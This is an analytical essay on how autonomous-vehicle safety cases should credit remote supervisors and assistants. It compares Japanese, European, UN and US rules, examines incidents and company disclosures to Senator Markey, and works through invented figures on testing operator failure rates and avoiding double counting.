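Japan has had a permit for Level 4 services since April 1, 2023. City-Yuwa Partners' *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an overview by a Japanese law firm, explains that the law calls such a service "specified autonomous driving" and excludes it from the legal definition of driving. A company submits an operation plan to the public safety commission of the prefecture, which considers five criteria:

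1. The vehicle is capable of Level 4 operation.
2. The service stays within the conditions approved for the automated system.
3. The company and its staff can be expected to carry out their required measures smoothly and reliably.
4. The service doesn't risk significant disruption to other traffic.
5. It transports people or goods in a way that benefits local residents.

Under Saitama Prefectural Police's *審査基準* (review criteria, 2023), the commission must grant the permit if the plan meets all five criteria and nothing disqualifies the applicant. The third criterion makes the staff a condition of approval.

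The supervisor, the most important member of staff, either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. For remote monitoring, the company must install equipment that shows the vehicle's location and relays pictures and sound from inside and outside it (Jiji Press, *自動運転「レベル4」解禁 自家用車は対象外*, 2023). The company must also appoint someone who can carry out the supervisor's duties at the scene (加藤, *レベル４の自動運転移動サービスにおける乗務員乗車型と遠隔監視型について*, 2023).

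The supervisor has to respond when automated driving becomes impossible or the vehicle meets a situation that its equipment can't handle, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. The supervisor also takes over some of a driver's duties, including reporting accidents. The law requires training for this work but no driving licence, since the supervisor isn't driving.

Those duties don't include preventing a collision in the next few seconds. If a Level 4 vehicle can't continue, its system must stop it safely without handing over to a driver. Japanese and British law are alike in that the vehicle must manage its own fallback and a person deals with what happens next. But Japan requires a named individual to monitor the vehicle or ride in it, while the British Act so far only describes an organisation's responsibilities.

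None of the five criteria sets a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, so the commission has to judge whether the staff in a particular plan could do their jobs. One person may be able to supervise three slow carts on a closed path, but perhaps not three buses in a city. Small delivery robots come under a separate system in which companies only notify the authorities. Panasonic has tested ten of these robots with a single operator since January 2025, according to City-Yuwa Partners.

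### The Eiheiji carts

Eiheiji started Japan's first Level 4 service on May 21, 2023, ten days after receiving the permit (METI, 2023). Modified electric golf carts follow a guide wire in the road at 12 km/h. They run for about 2 km along a former railway line that is now a path for pedestrians and cyclists. One person remotely supervises up to three carts, with no staff on board, according to Eiheiji Town's *自動運転「ZEN drive」の取組について* (2023).

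The town had run a Level 3 service since 2021. Before approving the cart for Level 4, the transport ministry had to be satisfied that the cart could stop safely by itself after a fault or a sudden change in the weather. MLIT's *国内初！ 運転者を必要としない自動運転車（レベル４）の認可について* (2023) states that the cart needs no driver, on board or remote. The ministry's approval of the vehicle therefore didn't depend on a remote person, although the later permit for the service did.

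On October 29, 2023, a cart with four passengers hit the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 km/h. One of its sensors had recognised the bicycle, but its camera had not. The cart detected the collision and made an emergency stop, and nobody on board was hurt. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the town suspended the service and planned to improve the cart's visual recognition.

At 4 km/h, a cart covers 1.1 metres a second, so a supervisor who noticed the bicycle from 10 metres away would have had about nine seconds to act, longer than most road hazards allow. But the supervisor may have been watching two other carts, and would have had no warning from a camera that failed to recognise the bicycle. The town's remedy was a better camera system rather than closer supervision.

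The collision with a pedal shows that a service can meet the legal requirement for a supervisor and still have the kind of collision that a watchful person might have prevented. One collision can't show that supervisors are useless, and they may have prevented others that nobody recorded.

### The duty to provide an operator and the risk reduction

A company might argue that the law wouldn't require a remote supervisor unless supervisors made vehicles safer. The following invented figures show why a safety case can't use the requirement in this way. Three services each have 100 dangerous events a year that would end in harm without a supervisor:

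| Service | Supervisor's work | Harmful events prevented | Safety credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Watches one slow cart | 40 | 40% |
| B | Watches three carts | 15 | 15% |
| C | Deals with police, passengers and breakdowns | 0 | None |

All three services could satisfy the same law. The supervisor in service C is still useful, because without a driver somebody else has to report accidents and respond to police officers. Legislators can reasonably require a person for those jobs without knowing whether that person prevents collisions.

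Officials may also require a remote supervisor as a precaution, because they don't yet know how well the vehicles work. A requirement made for that reason is a poor basis for claiming a particular benefit from the supervisor. The permit shows that the supervisor exists and that officials expect the staff to do their jobs, but the company still has to measure how much harm the supervisor prevents.

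### Germany, the European Union and the UN regulation

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since it amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The owner must provide a *technical supervisor*, who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor contacts the passengers and takes any measures needed for traffic safety. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

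In Germany, an autonomous vehicle that loses its radio link to the supervisor must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. This makes the supervisor more important than a remote assistant at Waymo, whose cars can keep driving after losing the link until they find a suitable place to pull over. But the safeguard after a lost link is still that the vehicle stops itself, which carries its own risks. Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect in December 2025.

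Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer's safety concept may include a *remote intervention operator*, someone outside the vehicle who can perform the tasks of an on-board operator. This operator is not allowed to drive, and the ADS continues to perform the driving task. Approval therefore depends on the operator only if the manufacturer chooses a design that needs one.

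The UN regulation for driverless systems, which governments adopted in June 2026, relies more on the manufacturer's own argument. The Department for Transport expected it to come into force in early 2027. The regulation requires a safety management system, credible tests and a safety case, which the authorities audit. The standard is again a competent and careful human driver. The department's summary mentions no staffing ratio or response time for remote operators. If a manufacturer's safety case depends on remote operators, the auditor has to check the evidence for relying on them. British reviewers already use a draft of the regulation to assess pilots.

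### The United States

State rules focus mainly on remote staff who can help the emergency services. Since July 2026, California's AB 1777 has required driverless cars to have a voice link that lets police officers and firefighters at the scene talk to a remote human operator. When officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an emergency area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

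That two-minute limit is unusual because it gives the company a deadline that a regulator can check. It could well have helped on the evening of the San Francisco blackout, when dispatchers waited on hold. But the limit applies to sending the instruction to the fleet, and a car that is already stuck may not be able to follow it. A company could seek credit for clearing emergency areas only if it also measured how long its cars took to get out of the way.

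Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in 2026 after the vehicles blocked emergency crews. The new rules require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, and they strengthen oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A response plan can list whom firefighters should call about a car in their way, but it isn't evidence that the person who answers can move the car in time.

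US federal law does not require anyone to approve a robotaxi's safety case before the car goes into service. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it suspects a defect. Its inquiries into how Waymo's cars drive around school buses began this way, after the cars were on the road.

In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey (2026) called for an investigation of remote assistance across the industry. He wrote that remote operators may be "an important redundancy mechanism" but can add new risks without proper oversight. Both claims are plausible, but neither includes a figure that a regulator could use.

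On the same day, March 31, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) announced a forthcoming bill that would set standards for remote operators' location, connection delay and qualifications, and require companies to report on their operations. The standards could remove some poor practices, but a licensed operator in the United States with a fast connection can still give a car the wrong answer. The reporting requirement would be more useful for judging safety credit if companies had to include dangerous events in which no request reached an operator.

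## Evidence needed to show that remote intervention works

To find out how much harm its remote operators prevent, a developer has to start from the dangerous situations in which they were needed. Here are invented results for one fleet over a year:

| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Situations that would have ended in harm without help | 200 |
| The car asked for help | 150 |
| An answer arrived in time | 135 |
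| The answer was correct | 126 |
| The car avoided the harm | 120 |
| Harmful events that wrong answers caused in otherwise safe situations | 4 |

Remote intervention failed on 80 of 200 demands, a probability of failure on demand of 0.4. Of the 135 answers that arrived in time, 126 (93 percent) were correct, but that figure excludes late and missing answers. The operators also caused 4 events, so they prevented a net 116.

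The first number is the hardest to get, because request logs leave out the dangers that a car didn't recognise. One way to estimate it is to compare a search of the driving records with reports from police, bus cameras and the public. Suppose the search finds 40 dangerous situations and outsiders report 30, with 20 on both lists. The search found two-thirds of the situations that outsiders reported, so it probably found about two-thirds of all dangerous situations, which would make the total about 60. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both sources miss the same kind of event, such as a near miss on an empty street at night.

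When a safety case reports response times, it should count unanswered requests as late. The average response time that Waymo described in its letter to Markey is measured from a request to the arrival of an agent's response, so it leaves out requests that nobody answers.

### Sessions, trips and average accuracy

The number of remote sessions is weak evidence about safety. Waymo's cars request advice even when they could confidently proceed without it, so operators may handle many sessions while preventing very little harm. If the number falls, the software may have improved, or it may be failing to request help when it needs it. A log can also record a session as answered when it didn't solve the problem. For example, Axios reported on a shooting in Austin where a remote session didn't solve the problem and a police officer had to drive the car away.

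The share of trips that succeed is an even weaker measure. Suppose a fleet makes 400,000 trips a week, and on 40 of them only an operator can prevent harm. If operators fail on 20 of those 40, 99.995 percent of all trips still succeed.

The developers' letters describe other checks on their staff. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, Motional measures completed interactions and the time they take, and Tesla audits random help requests. These are sensible ways to manage a control room, but they can hide failures on the few dangerous requests. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are dangerous and operators answer 80 of those and 9,880 of the others correctly, their overall accuracy is 99.6 percent, even though they fail on a fifth of the dangerous requests. A random audit of 200 requests would include only about two dangerous ones, so the developer needs to identify the dangerous requests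 and review them separately.

Crashes in which the vehicle sent no request for help also need a review. Interiano wrote that Aurora requires a safety analysis after an event such as a crash during an active remote assistance session. A crash without a session may be more informative, because the truck may have needed help but failed to request it.

### How many demands are enough

If operators fail on each demand with probability *p*, and the demands are independent, the chance that they get through *n* demands without a failure is:

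(1 − p)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 29, this is 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, so operators who fail one time in ten would handle 29 demands without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. A developer whose operators handle 29 representative demands without a failure can therefore be 95 percent confident that their failure probability is below 0.1, the figure that process plants usually claim. To support a figure below 0.01 with the same confidence, the operators would have to handle 299 such demands without a failure.

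A failure makes the test longer:

| Failures | Demands needed to support a probability below 0.1 | Demands needed to support a probability below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The developer should fix the number of demands before testing starts. With one failure in 29 demands, it can claim only that the probability of failure is below about 0.15. If it then added 17 more demands and used the second row, operators who fail one time in ten would pass this two-stage test about 7 percent of the time, rather than the intended 5, and each further extension would give them another chance to pass.

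Good operators are also likely to fail a short test that allows no failures. A team that fails 5 percent of the time has only a 23 percent chance of handling 29 demands without a failure. A developer that expects occasional mistakes should plan a longer test that allows for some.

The same arithmetic works for response times. If the slowest of 29 representative answers took 50 seconds, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of answers take 50 seconds or less. Making the same claim about 99 percent of answers requires 299 representative answers.

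These results apply to real service only if the test demands are representative of it. Suppose 20 of the 29 demands were easy and 9 were hard. Nine successes support only a failure probability below 0.28 on hard demands. In a larger test with 270 easy demands and 30 hard ones, operators who fail only on 6 of the hard ones have a failure rate of 2 percent. If half of the demands in real service are hard, that rate will be about 10 percent.

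The demands also have to be independent. If one agent answers 29 questions about the same junction, the developer learns only how that agent handles that junction.

The 20 hazard scenarios that Ma and colleagues identified for remotely supervised fleets would be a good starting point for choosing demands. Testing each scenario 29 times would take 580 tests. If operators failed one time in ten in every scenario, they would still pass all 29 tests by luck in about one of the 20.

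### Comparing test methods

| Method | What it measures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logged field events | Real dangers and their outcomes | Dangerous events are rare, and missed requests leave no entry |
| Planted test requests | Operators' judgement during normal work | They don't test whether the car notices a danger |
| Simulator trials | Responses to scenes too dangerous to stage on a road | Participants know that nobody can get hurt |
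| Replay without the human | Whether harm would have followed | It relies on a model of how other people would have reacted |
| Drills with cut links or surges | Failures that affect many vehicles at once | Each drill counts as only one event |

**Field events** are the most realistic evidence, but they accumulate slowly. A fleet with 20 dangerous events a year would need about a year and a half to collect 29 events and 15 years to collect 299, by which time the early ones would be out of date. Motional's requests, for example, have changed so much since 2022 that a record from that year would mostly cover a problem its agents now seldom see.

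**Planted requests** are much faster. The developer mixes recorded scenes with known answers into the normal queue, without telling the agents which they are or sending their answers to a real car. If each of Waymo's roughly 70 agents on duty received one per shift, over three shifts a day, the company would collect about 210 answers a day and pass 299 on the second day. At 30 seconds each, the requests would take less than two hours of agents' time a day in total. They would be a good way to measure how often agents misread a school bus's signals.

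But 299 correct answers support only a claim about judgement, not about whether the cars ask for help when they need it.

**Simulators** let a developer repeat the same dangerous scene with many operators. Waymo trains its remote agents on playbacks of real events, and May Mobility builds simulations of interactions that an agent could have handled better. A developer should reserve some scenes for testing, since an agent who has practised a scene may remember the answer.

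**Drills** can check emergency plans, such as Waymo's plan to move work to another centre and Zoox's plan to call in more staff or reduce the number of available robotaxis. A developer could shut a centre without warning, or send hundreds of simulated requests at once to recreate an event like the San Francisco blackout. Each drill tests only one surge, however many requests it contains. At one drill a month, 29 drills would take almost two and a half years.

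A developer needs to test how both the vehicle and the control room handle a lost link. Brettin and colleagues simulated lost links on only one straight road, so the developer would also have to simulate its own routes and count how often its links fail in practice.

### Safety drivers and replay

A safety driver in the vehicle lets a developer observe remote operators' mistakes on real roads before they hurt anyone. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied 25 remote drivers who covered 14,291 km in Las Vegas during their training. The trainees drove in daylight, without rain, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph. Safety drivers took over 183 times because of a remote driver's mistake, or about once every 78 km. This count excludes takeovers caused by technical failures or other people's bad driving.

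In 69 cases, the remote driver didn't react properly to another road user or an obstacle. These mistakes became much rarer with practice:

| Remote driving experience | Drivers | Mistakes of this kind | Distance per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 km | 25 | 49 | 84 km |
| 200–500 km | 18 | 15 | 366 km |
| 500–800 km | 16 | 5 | 933 km |

Practice probably explains much of the improvement, but the last row of the table has no data from nine of the 25 drivers. If weaker drivers were more likely to drop out, the table exaggerates how much the others learned. Either way, a developer shouldn't use experienced drivers' results to support a service that employs new ones. About 61 percent of these mistakes happened below 6 mph, so low speed didn't prevent them, though a collision at that speed is less likely to injure anyone.

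The study doesn't give a failure probability, because it counts mistakes per kilometre rather than per dangerous situation. Hans and Adamy also acknowledge that they don't know whether the mistakes would have led to danger. Hans works for Vay, which built the system.

Replay can help with that question. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied it to safety drivers' takeovers during 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix:

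1. They gave the car's software its position, speed and sensor data from before the takeover, and simulated what it would have done next.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ran into the recorded position of anyone else.
3. If it did, they replaced that person's recorded movements with a model of how a human would have reacted to the car.
4. If the two still touched, they counted a contact that the safety driver had prevented.

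The study identified 29 contacts that would have occurred without a takeover. More than 99.9 percent of takeovers prevented no contact, which implies over 29,000 takeovers in total. Counting each takeover as a prevented collision would have overstated the benefit more than a thousandfold.

Another 18 contacts actually happened, one of them in a car without a safety driver. The safety drivers therefore seem to have prevented roughly 60 percent of the contacts that would have occurred without them. In 14 of the 18, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. A person in the car can do little to prevent that, and a remote operator with a delayed view could hardly do more.

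These results are from 2019 software and shouldn't go into a current safety case, but the method would suit remote operators. Its main difficulty is predicting what other people would have done. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls this critical to knowing whether a collision would have happened, and warns against relying on simulation alone. Schwall and colleagues had to predict only a few seconds. If an operator moves a car off a tram line after two minutes, a replay without the operator has to continue until the next tram arrives. The recorded traffic soon stops being a useful guide, so the tram timetable would be better evidence for that hazard.

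### What companies have disclosed

Senator Markey asked the seven developers how often remote sessions occur and what proportion of them change the vehicle's plan. None gave him these figures. Waymo called them trade secrets and said the raw number of requests is immaterial to understanding how its ADS performs. May Mobility wrote that figures from different companies aren't comparable and could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy, and Tesla didn't address the question in its letter.

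The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says that how often the cars get help is critical to understanding their safety risks and true level of autonomy. Waymo and May Mobility are right that the number of requests would be easy to misread, but Waymo could have published both that number and the figure showing how often a human's answer makes a difference, with an explanation. The trade-secret argument is also weaker for the evidence most important to a safety case, because a competitor would learn very little about the software from the percentage of dangerous test requests that agents answer wrongly.

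Motional reported that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss. But according to Markey's office, the company's vehicles typically operate with a person supervising on board. That person may have stepped in before a remote agent's mistake could cause a near miss.

Waymo has gone further than the others by paying for an outside audit. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its remote assistance policies and practices for several months and found them in line with the AVSC's guidance. In a separate audit of the safety case programme, the auditors interviewed employees and reviewed how staff create claims and choose evidence. They found that it conformed to another AVSC document and the standard ISO 15026-2.

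The announcement gives no error rate, response time or number of dangerous requests. It came out two months before the agent's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. The auditors may have been right, since a programme can follow the guidance and still produce a bad answer. In a future audit, the auditors could measure performance directly by choosing 299 recorded dangerous scenes, planting them in the queue and publishing the results.

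### Why crash records can't isolate the operators

Waymo's best public evidence is its crash record. The company told Senator Ed Markey that its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers over 127 million miles. It has since updated the figure to 95 percent fewer over 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Its cars had about 3 such crashes, compared with the 58 it would expect from human drivers in the same areas.

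An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)).

This is strong evidence that Waymo's service as a whole is safer than human driving. But all of those miles had remote assistance available, and Waymo itself credits the assistance with helping it expand safely. The record therefore can't show what would have happened without the agents. Here are three possibilities that all fit the 3 serious crashes:

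| What the agents did | Serious crashes without agents | Reduction without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented 3 | 6 | 90% |
| Made no difference | 3 | 95% |
| Caused 1 | 2 | 97% |

More miles would make the 95 percent more precise without showing which row is right.

The comparison also leaves out some harm that agents might cause or prevent, because it counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a rider swerves to avoid a car that an agent wrongly sent through a red light, and falls without touching it, the injury isn't counted. Harm to a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stopped robotaxi isn't counted either.

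To isolate the agents' effect, a developer has to keep the cars and roads the same and change only the human help. It can't ethically withhold help from a car on a tram line, but it could use the many requests that Waymo's software resolves before an agent replies. Agents could finish answering these requests without sending the car their answers, and reviewers could then compare each agent's decision with the software's. If the agents would have prevented 30 dangerous moves and caused 5, that would be direct evidence that they help with those requests. The result wouldn't apply to requests the software can't resolve, which are probably harder for people too.

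## Does crediting remote operators inflate claimed safety?

If a developer credits its remote operators without good evidence of how many collisions they prevent, its cars may look safer than they are. Suppose a regulator allows a robotaxi fleet one serious collision per 10 million miles, and the software alone would have one per 2 million. If the developer assumes that operators prevent 90 percent of these collisions, it can claim one per 20 million. If operators prevent only half, the fleet has one per 4 million, which is five times the claimed rate and 2.5 times the limit.

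The objection to crediting operators runs as follows:

1. The safety case assumes that operators pay attention, respond in time and can succeed where the robot's software has failed.
2. Real operators often can't do this.
3. Developers rarely measure how much harm their operators prevent.
4. The claimed risk is therefore too low.
5. As a result, companies put weak autonomy on the road sooner.

### The operator that a safety case assumes

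A safety case can credit a remote operator and still allow for mistakes. Process plants usually claim a failure probability of 0.1 for their operators, but that is too low for a remote operator who depends on the same cameras as the software that has failed.

Rules can also assume a capable human without giving any number. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of who gets blamed when automation fails, reports that an aircraft autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The certification does not cover whether pilots can use that time well.

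In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One pilot raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. After 77 seconds the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet, high enough to recover, but it crashed about three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The crew had time to recover and still responded wrongly, so a robotaxi's safety case is incomplete if it proves that the car gives an operator 30 seconds but not that operators make the right decision in that time.

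### Watching for mistakes and answering questions

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people make poor backups for machines. Even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Skills also fade without use. Understanding what a process is doing takes time, so operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over.

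This is strong evidence against crediting a supervisor who watches robotaxis for rare mistakes. It is weaker evidence against crediting an assistant who waits for requests, because the request draws the assistant's attention and a blocked lane is much easier to understand than a chemical plant. Whether real assistants fall short depends on the question they are asked and how long the car can wait.

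Another of Bainbridge's ironies is that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, so the remaining work may be the hardest. This problem gets worse as software improves. Suppose a fleet sends its remote assistants 900 easy requests a day, which they get wrong 1 percent of the time, and 100 hard ones, which they get wrong 10 percent of the time. They make 19 mistakes in 1,000 requests, an error rate of 1.9 percent. If new software then handles all the easy requests, the assistants make only 10 mistakes a day, but their error rate rises to 10 percent. A safety case that still used 1.9 percent would understate the error rate by a factor of about five.

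Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators rarely have to step in. A developer that receives fewer requests each year may instead be tempted to cut training along with staff.

### Does missing evidence make the claimed risk too low?

Developers may have measured how much harm their operators prevent, but they have withheld most of the figures. Markey (2026) told the US vehicle safety regulator that the industry's promise of fewer deaths depends on "an honest accounting of how these vehicles operate".

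A missing measurement makes a risk estimate uncertain, but not necessarily too low. There is reason to expect underestimates, though, because developers benefit from low estimates, and tests on ordinary requests leave out power cuts and hazards that neither the car nor the operator can see. Without access to the safety cases, nobody outside the companies can show that a particular one overstates safety.

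Overstating how many collisions remote operators prevent would put weaker software on the road sooner. To meet a limit of one collision per 10 million miles without operators, the software has to achieve that rate by itself. If operators are assumed to prevent 90 percent of collisions, software that would cause one per million miles, ten times the limit, can still appear to meet it.

Koopman believes something like this has happened. He calls the safety case for remote assistance "fundamentally broken" and regards the industry's account of it as a way to avoid accountability for removing safety drivers too early. Companies have a financial incentive to remove them, since a safety driver can look after only one car. But Koopman accepts in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that any useful robot will sometimes meet a situation it can't handle, and that getting help safely is a useful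 feature.

Waymo's cars have a much better crash record than human drivers. This is the best evidence against the charge of weak autonomy, but the cars achieved that record with remote help available.

### Counting the same help twice

Suppose a fleet would have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles without remote help, but its operators prevent 4 of them, so it records 6. If the developer then subtracts 40 percent from the 6 to credit the operators, it counts their work twice and claims a rate of 3.6.

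This error grows as the operators get better. If they prevented 9 of the 10 crashes, the record would contain 1 crash. Subtracting another 90 percent would give 0.1, a tenth of the true rate.

The developer can avoid double counting by starting from the 10 crashes and subtracting 4, or by using the 6 and subtracting nothing. The second method is easier because the developer can count the 6 but has to estimate the 10. Double counting can also make a service look worse than it is. If a wrong answer caused one of the 6 crashes, the record already includes that crash, and the developer shouldn't add it again.

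A reader can also count remote agents twice without doing any arithmetic. Waymo's letter to Markey presents the company's crash record and, a page later, describes requests for help as "a helpful safety redundancy". Waymo doesn't subtract anything for the redundancy, so it hasn't counted its agents twice. But a reader would count them twice by crediting the record to the software alone and then assuming that the agents made the cars safer still.

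### The companies' case for claiming no credit

Most developers publicly say that their vehicles are safe without remote help. Aurora requires that an unanswered request not affect a truck's safety, according to Interiano. Zoox says its robotaxis can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection, and that its staff don't have to respond in real time to avoid a collision. Motional doesn't use remote assistance as "a substitute for autonomy capability or as a failsafe". Waymo's software can use or reject remote staff's advice.

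AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* explains the industry's guidance on remote assistance, which contains the reasoning behind this position. Remote assistants save the company the cost and delay of sending somebody to a stuck car, and noticing danger isn't their job.

If a safety case really gives remote operators no credit, their failures to help can't make its risk estimate too low. A reviewer can check whether the cars stay safe without operators by switching off the remote help. The test should cover the whole fleet at once, because a single car waiting for an answer is much less dangerous than the hundreds that stopped during the San Francisco blackout.

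Some of the companies' language is hard to reconcile with this position. Tesla says its automated driving system is designed to drive safely without remote assistance, but also that its assistants "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety". Both can be true, since a company can value a backup without relying on it in the safety case. But the public can't tell from such statements whether the safety case relies on the assistants.

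In *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, Yoshida reports another apparent inconsistency that Koopman has noticed. Companies deny that remote assistants have a safety role, but when asked about the assistants' qualifications, they emphasize safety records and close monitoring. Koopman takes this as a sign that the assistants do affect safety. He is right, but careful screening doesn't show that a company relies on its assistants to prevent harm. Waymo randomly tests 45 percent of its assistants for drugs and alcohol every three months. That would be sensible even if they never prevented a collision, because they could still cause one.

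### When a human answer releases a stopped car

Aurora's requirement covers the case where no remote operator answers, but a wrong answer needs a separate test. A car that stops for a possible school bus may be safe while it waits, but if the operator mistakenly answers "No," the car can drive past the children, as happened in Austin.

Suppose a fleet stops 10,000 times a year for buses that are picking up children, and each time the car asks a remote assistant whether to proceed. The safety case allows at most 5 illegal passes a year. If no assistant answers, the cars wait and make no illegal passes. If assistants always answer and the cars do what they say, the assistants can be wrong at most once in 2,000 answers. Process plants that credit an operator as a risk control usually assume the operator fails one time in ten. A developer that claims no credit for its assistants may therefore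 have to prove far better human performance than a developer that claims it.

Software that can reject a remote operator's advice protects against only some of the operator's mistakes. Waymo designs its cars to refuse unsafe paths, and checks with every software release that the system works as designed. But a car has little basis for rejecting an operator's answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself. In the slides for *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman responds "Apparently not for school buses" to the claim that the computer rejects bad advice.

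A developer can consistently claim no credit for remote assistants as long as its safety case includes the harm from their wrong answers. Saying that assistants have no safety role is inconsistent, and a developer that leaves out wrong answers for that reason can underestimate the risk even though it has claimed no benefit from its assistants.

### Koopman's argument about accountability

Koopman's main complaint is that denying the safety role lets companies avoid responsibility for mistakes. To show this, he imagines a shuttle that follows a fixed path, so that the only driving decisions are when to stop and go at traffic lights:

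1. A driver on board uses an accelerator and a brake. If the driver goes through a red light and causes a crash, the driver is responsible.
2. The company moves the driver to a control room with a video feed and the same pedals.
3. It replaces the pedals with two buttons, "stop" and "go".
4. Software takes over the decisions, but the driver still watches and corrects it.
5. When the software is unsure, it stops the shuttle and asks the driver whether the light is green or red.
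6. The software becomes reliable enough that the driver connects only to answer this question. The answer passes through a machine learning system, but pressing "go" still almost always makes the shuttle move.
7. The company changes the job title to "remote assistant" and announces that the software makes all the driving decisions.

Nothing technical changes in the last step, so it is hard to see why the person's responsibility should disappear there. But the job shrinks between steps 4 and 6, from watching the whole journey to answering one question, and the responsibility should shrink with it. Koopman accepts this, since he limits the responsibility of a person in this role to the particular decision.

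The job title affects how victims can sue under US law. Somebody hurt by a careless driver can sue for negligence. If the law treats the crash as a machine's mistake, the victim has to show that the product was defective. Koopman, who isn't a lawyer, describes that kind of case as more expensive and harder to win. He calls passing a human mistake through software in this way "accountability laundering".

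Koopman was more favourable when the industry's guidance was new. He told AutoVision News that it was "useful and timely" and that frequent calls for help might be a concern for costs but not for safety, though he warned of danger if a car failed to call when it should. More recently, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he strongly disagreed with any reading of the guidance that gives assistants no role in safety. Since the guidance came out, wrong answers from remote assistants have sent Waymo cars through a red light and past a school bus, which is a good reason to reject that reading.

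His argument is convincing about responsibility, but it doesn't show that assistants reduce risk.

### Blaming the nearest person

Holding remote assistants responsible also risks blaming them for a system they had little control over. Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

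One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have braked in time, were off. But press coverage quickly focused on the safety driver, and the local police chief suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault. The driver failed to brake in time, but she wasn't the only one who could have prevented the death.

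Crediting remote operators in a safety case could make developers more likely to blame them for collisions that had other causes. If a developer claims that operators will prevent 90 percent of collisions, each collision looks like an operator's failure, even if the display was poor or too many cars needed help at once. The developer might then replace the operator without revising the estimate.

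The companies' replies to Markey describe different ways of handling agents' mistakes. Waymo immediately withdraws the agent's certification and requires retraining. This makes sense if the agent was careless, but if the question was confusing, the next agent may well make the same mistake. Aurora investigates how the error occurred and may change its tools or procedures, which is more likely to fix a confusing question.

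Koopman would mainly hold the manufacturer accountable. If the computer accepts bad advice from a remote assistant, he would treat that as the computer's fault. He would hold assistants and their employers accountable only as far as they could have avoided contributing to the harm. This seems fair to assistants, and it gives the company that designs the questions they answer a reason to make those questions clear.

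### The case for giving credit

People do solve problems that software can't. Koopman told Yoshida that he couldn't imagine putting today's vehicles on the road without remote help. Future Transport News reported that a session at the InCabin Europe conference opened with a stronger claim, that safe autonomous driving is impossible without remote operations. That is too strong for a car that can always stop safely.

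Bainbridge thought that the operator's contribution might become more crucial as control systems became more advanced. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge, describes the variability of human behaviour as "an indispensable asset". The variability that makes operators hard to rely on also lets them deal with situations that nobody planned for. A safety case that counts only their mistakes omits this benefit.

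Refusing credit could also discourage useful staffing. Suppose a developer could prevent two collisions a year by hiring 50 extra operators for emergencies. If the regulator gives no credit for them, the developer pays 50 more salaries without improving its safety case. Developers already have a commercial reason to staff for ordinary days, because stuck cars don't earn fares. They have much less reason to pay for operators needed only during a blackout, so credit could make the most difference there.

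If a rule counted remote operators' mistakes but not their successes, asking for help would only increase the risk calculated in the safety case. A developer might then let the car's software decide alone in cases where a person would do better.

### Limited credit for slow hazards

A middle position is to credit operators only for hazards that develop slowly, and only as much as the developer has measured. Bainbridge drew a similar line for industrial plants. Operators can shut down a process by hand if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge advises against building the plant if such a response isn't possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

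Koopman takes a similar position from the other side of the debate. He suggests that a remote operator who joins only occasionally may be reliable only after the car has stabilized itself, even if the situation is still messy. He doesn't quantify the credit, but his description fits a car stopped in a live lane much better than one heading for a pedestrian.

An invented fleet has 100 dangerous events a year, each of which would end in harm without help. Of these, 60 leave only seconds to respond and 40 leave minutes. Operators prevent harm in 20 of the slow events and none of the fast ones, and their wrong answers cause 2 more harmful events. The true total is therefore 82 harmful events a year.

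| How the safety case treats operators | Harmful events it claims |
|---|---|
| They prevent 90% of all harm | 10 |
| They have no safety role | 100 |
| No credit, but wrong answers count | 102 |
| Measured credit for slow events, and wrong answers count | 82 |

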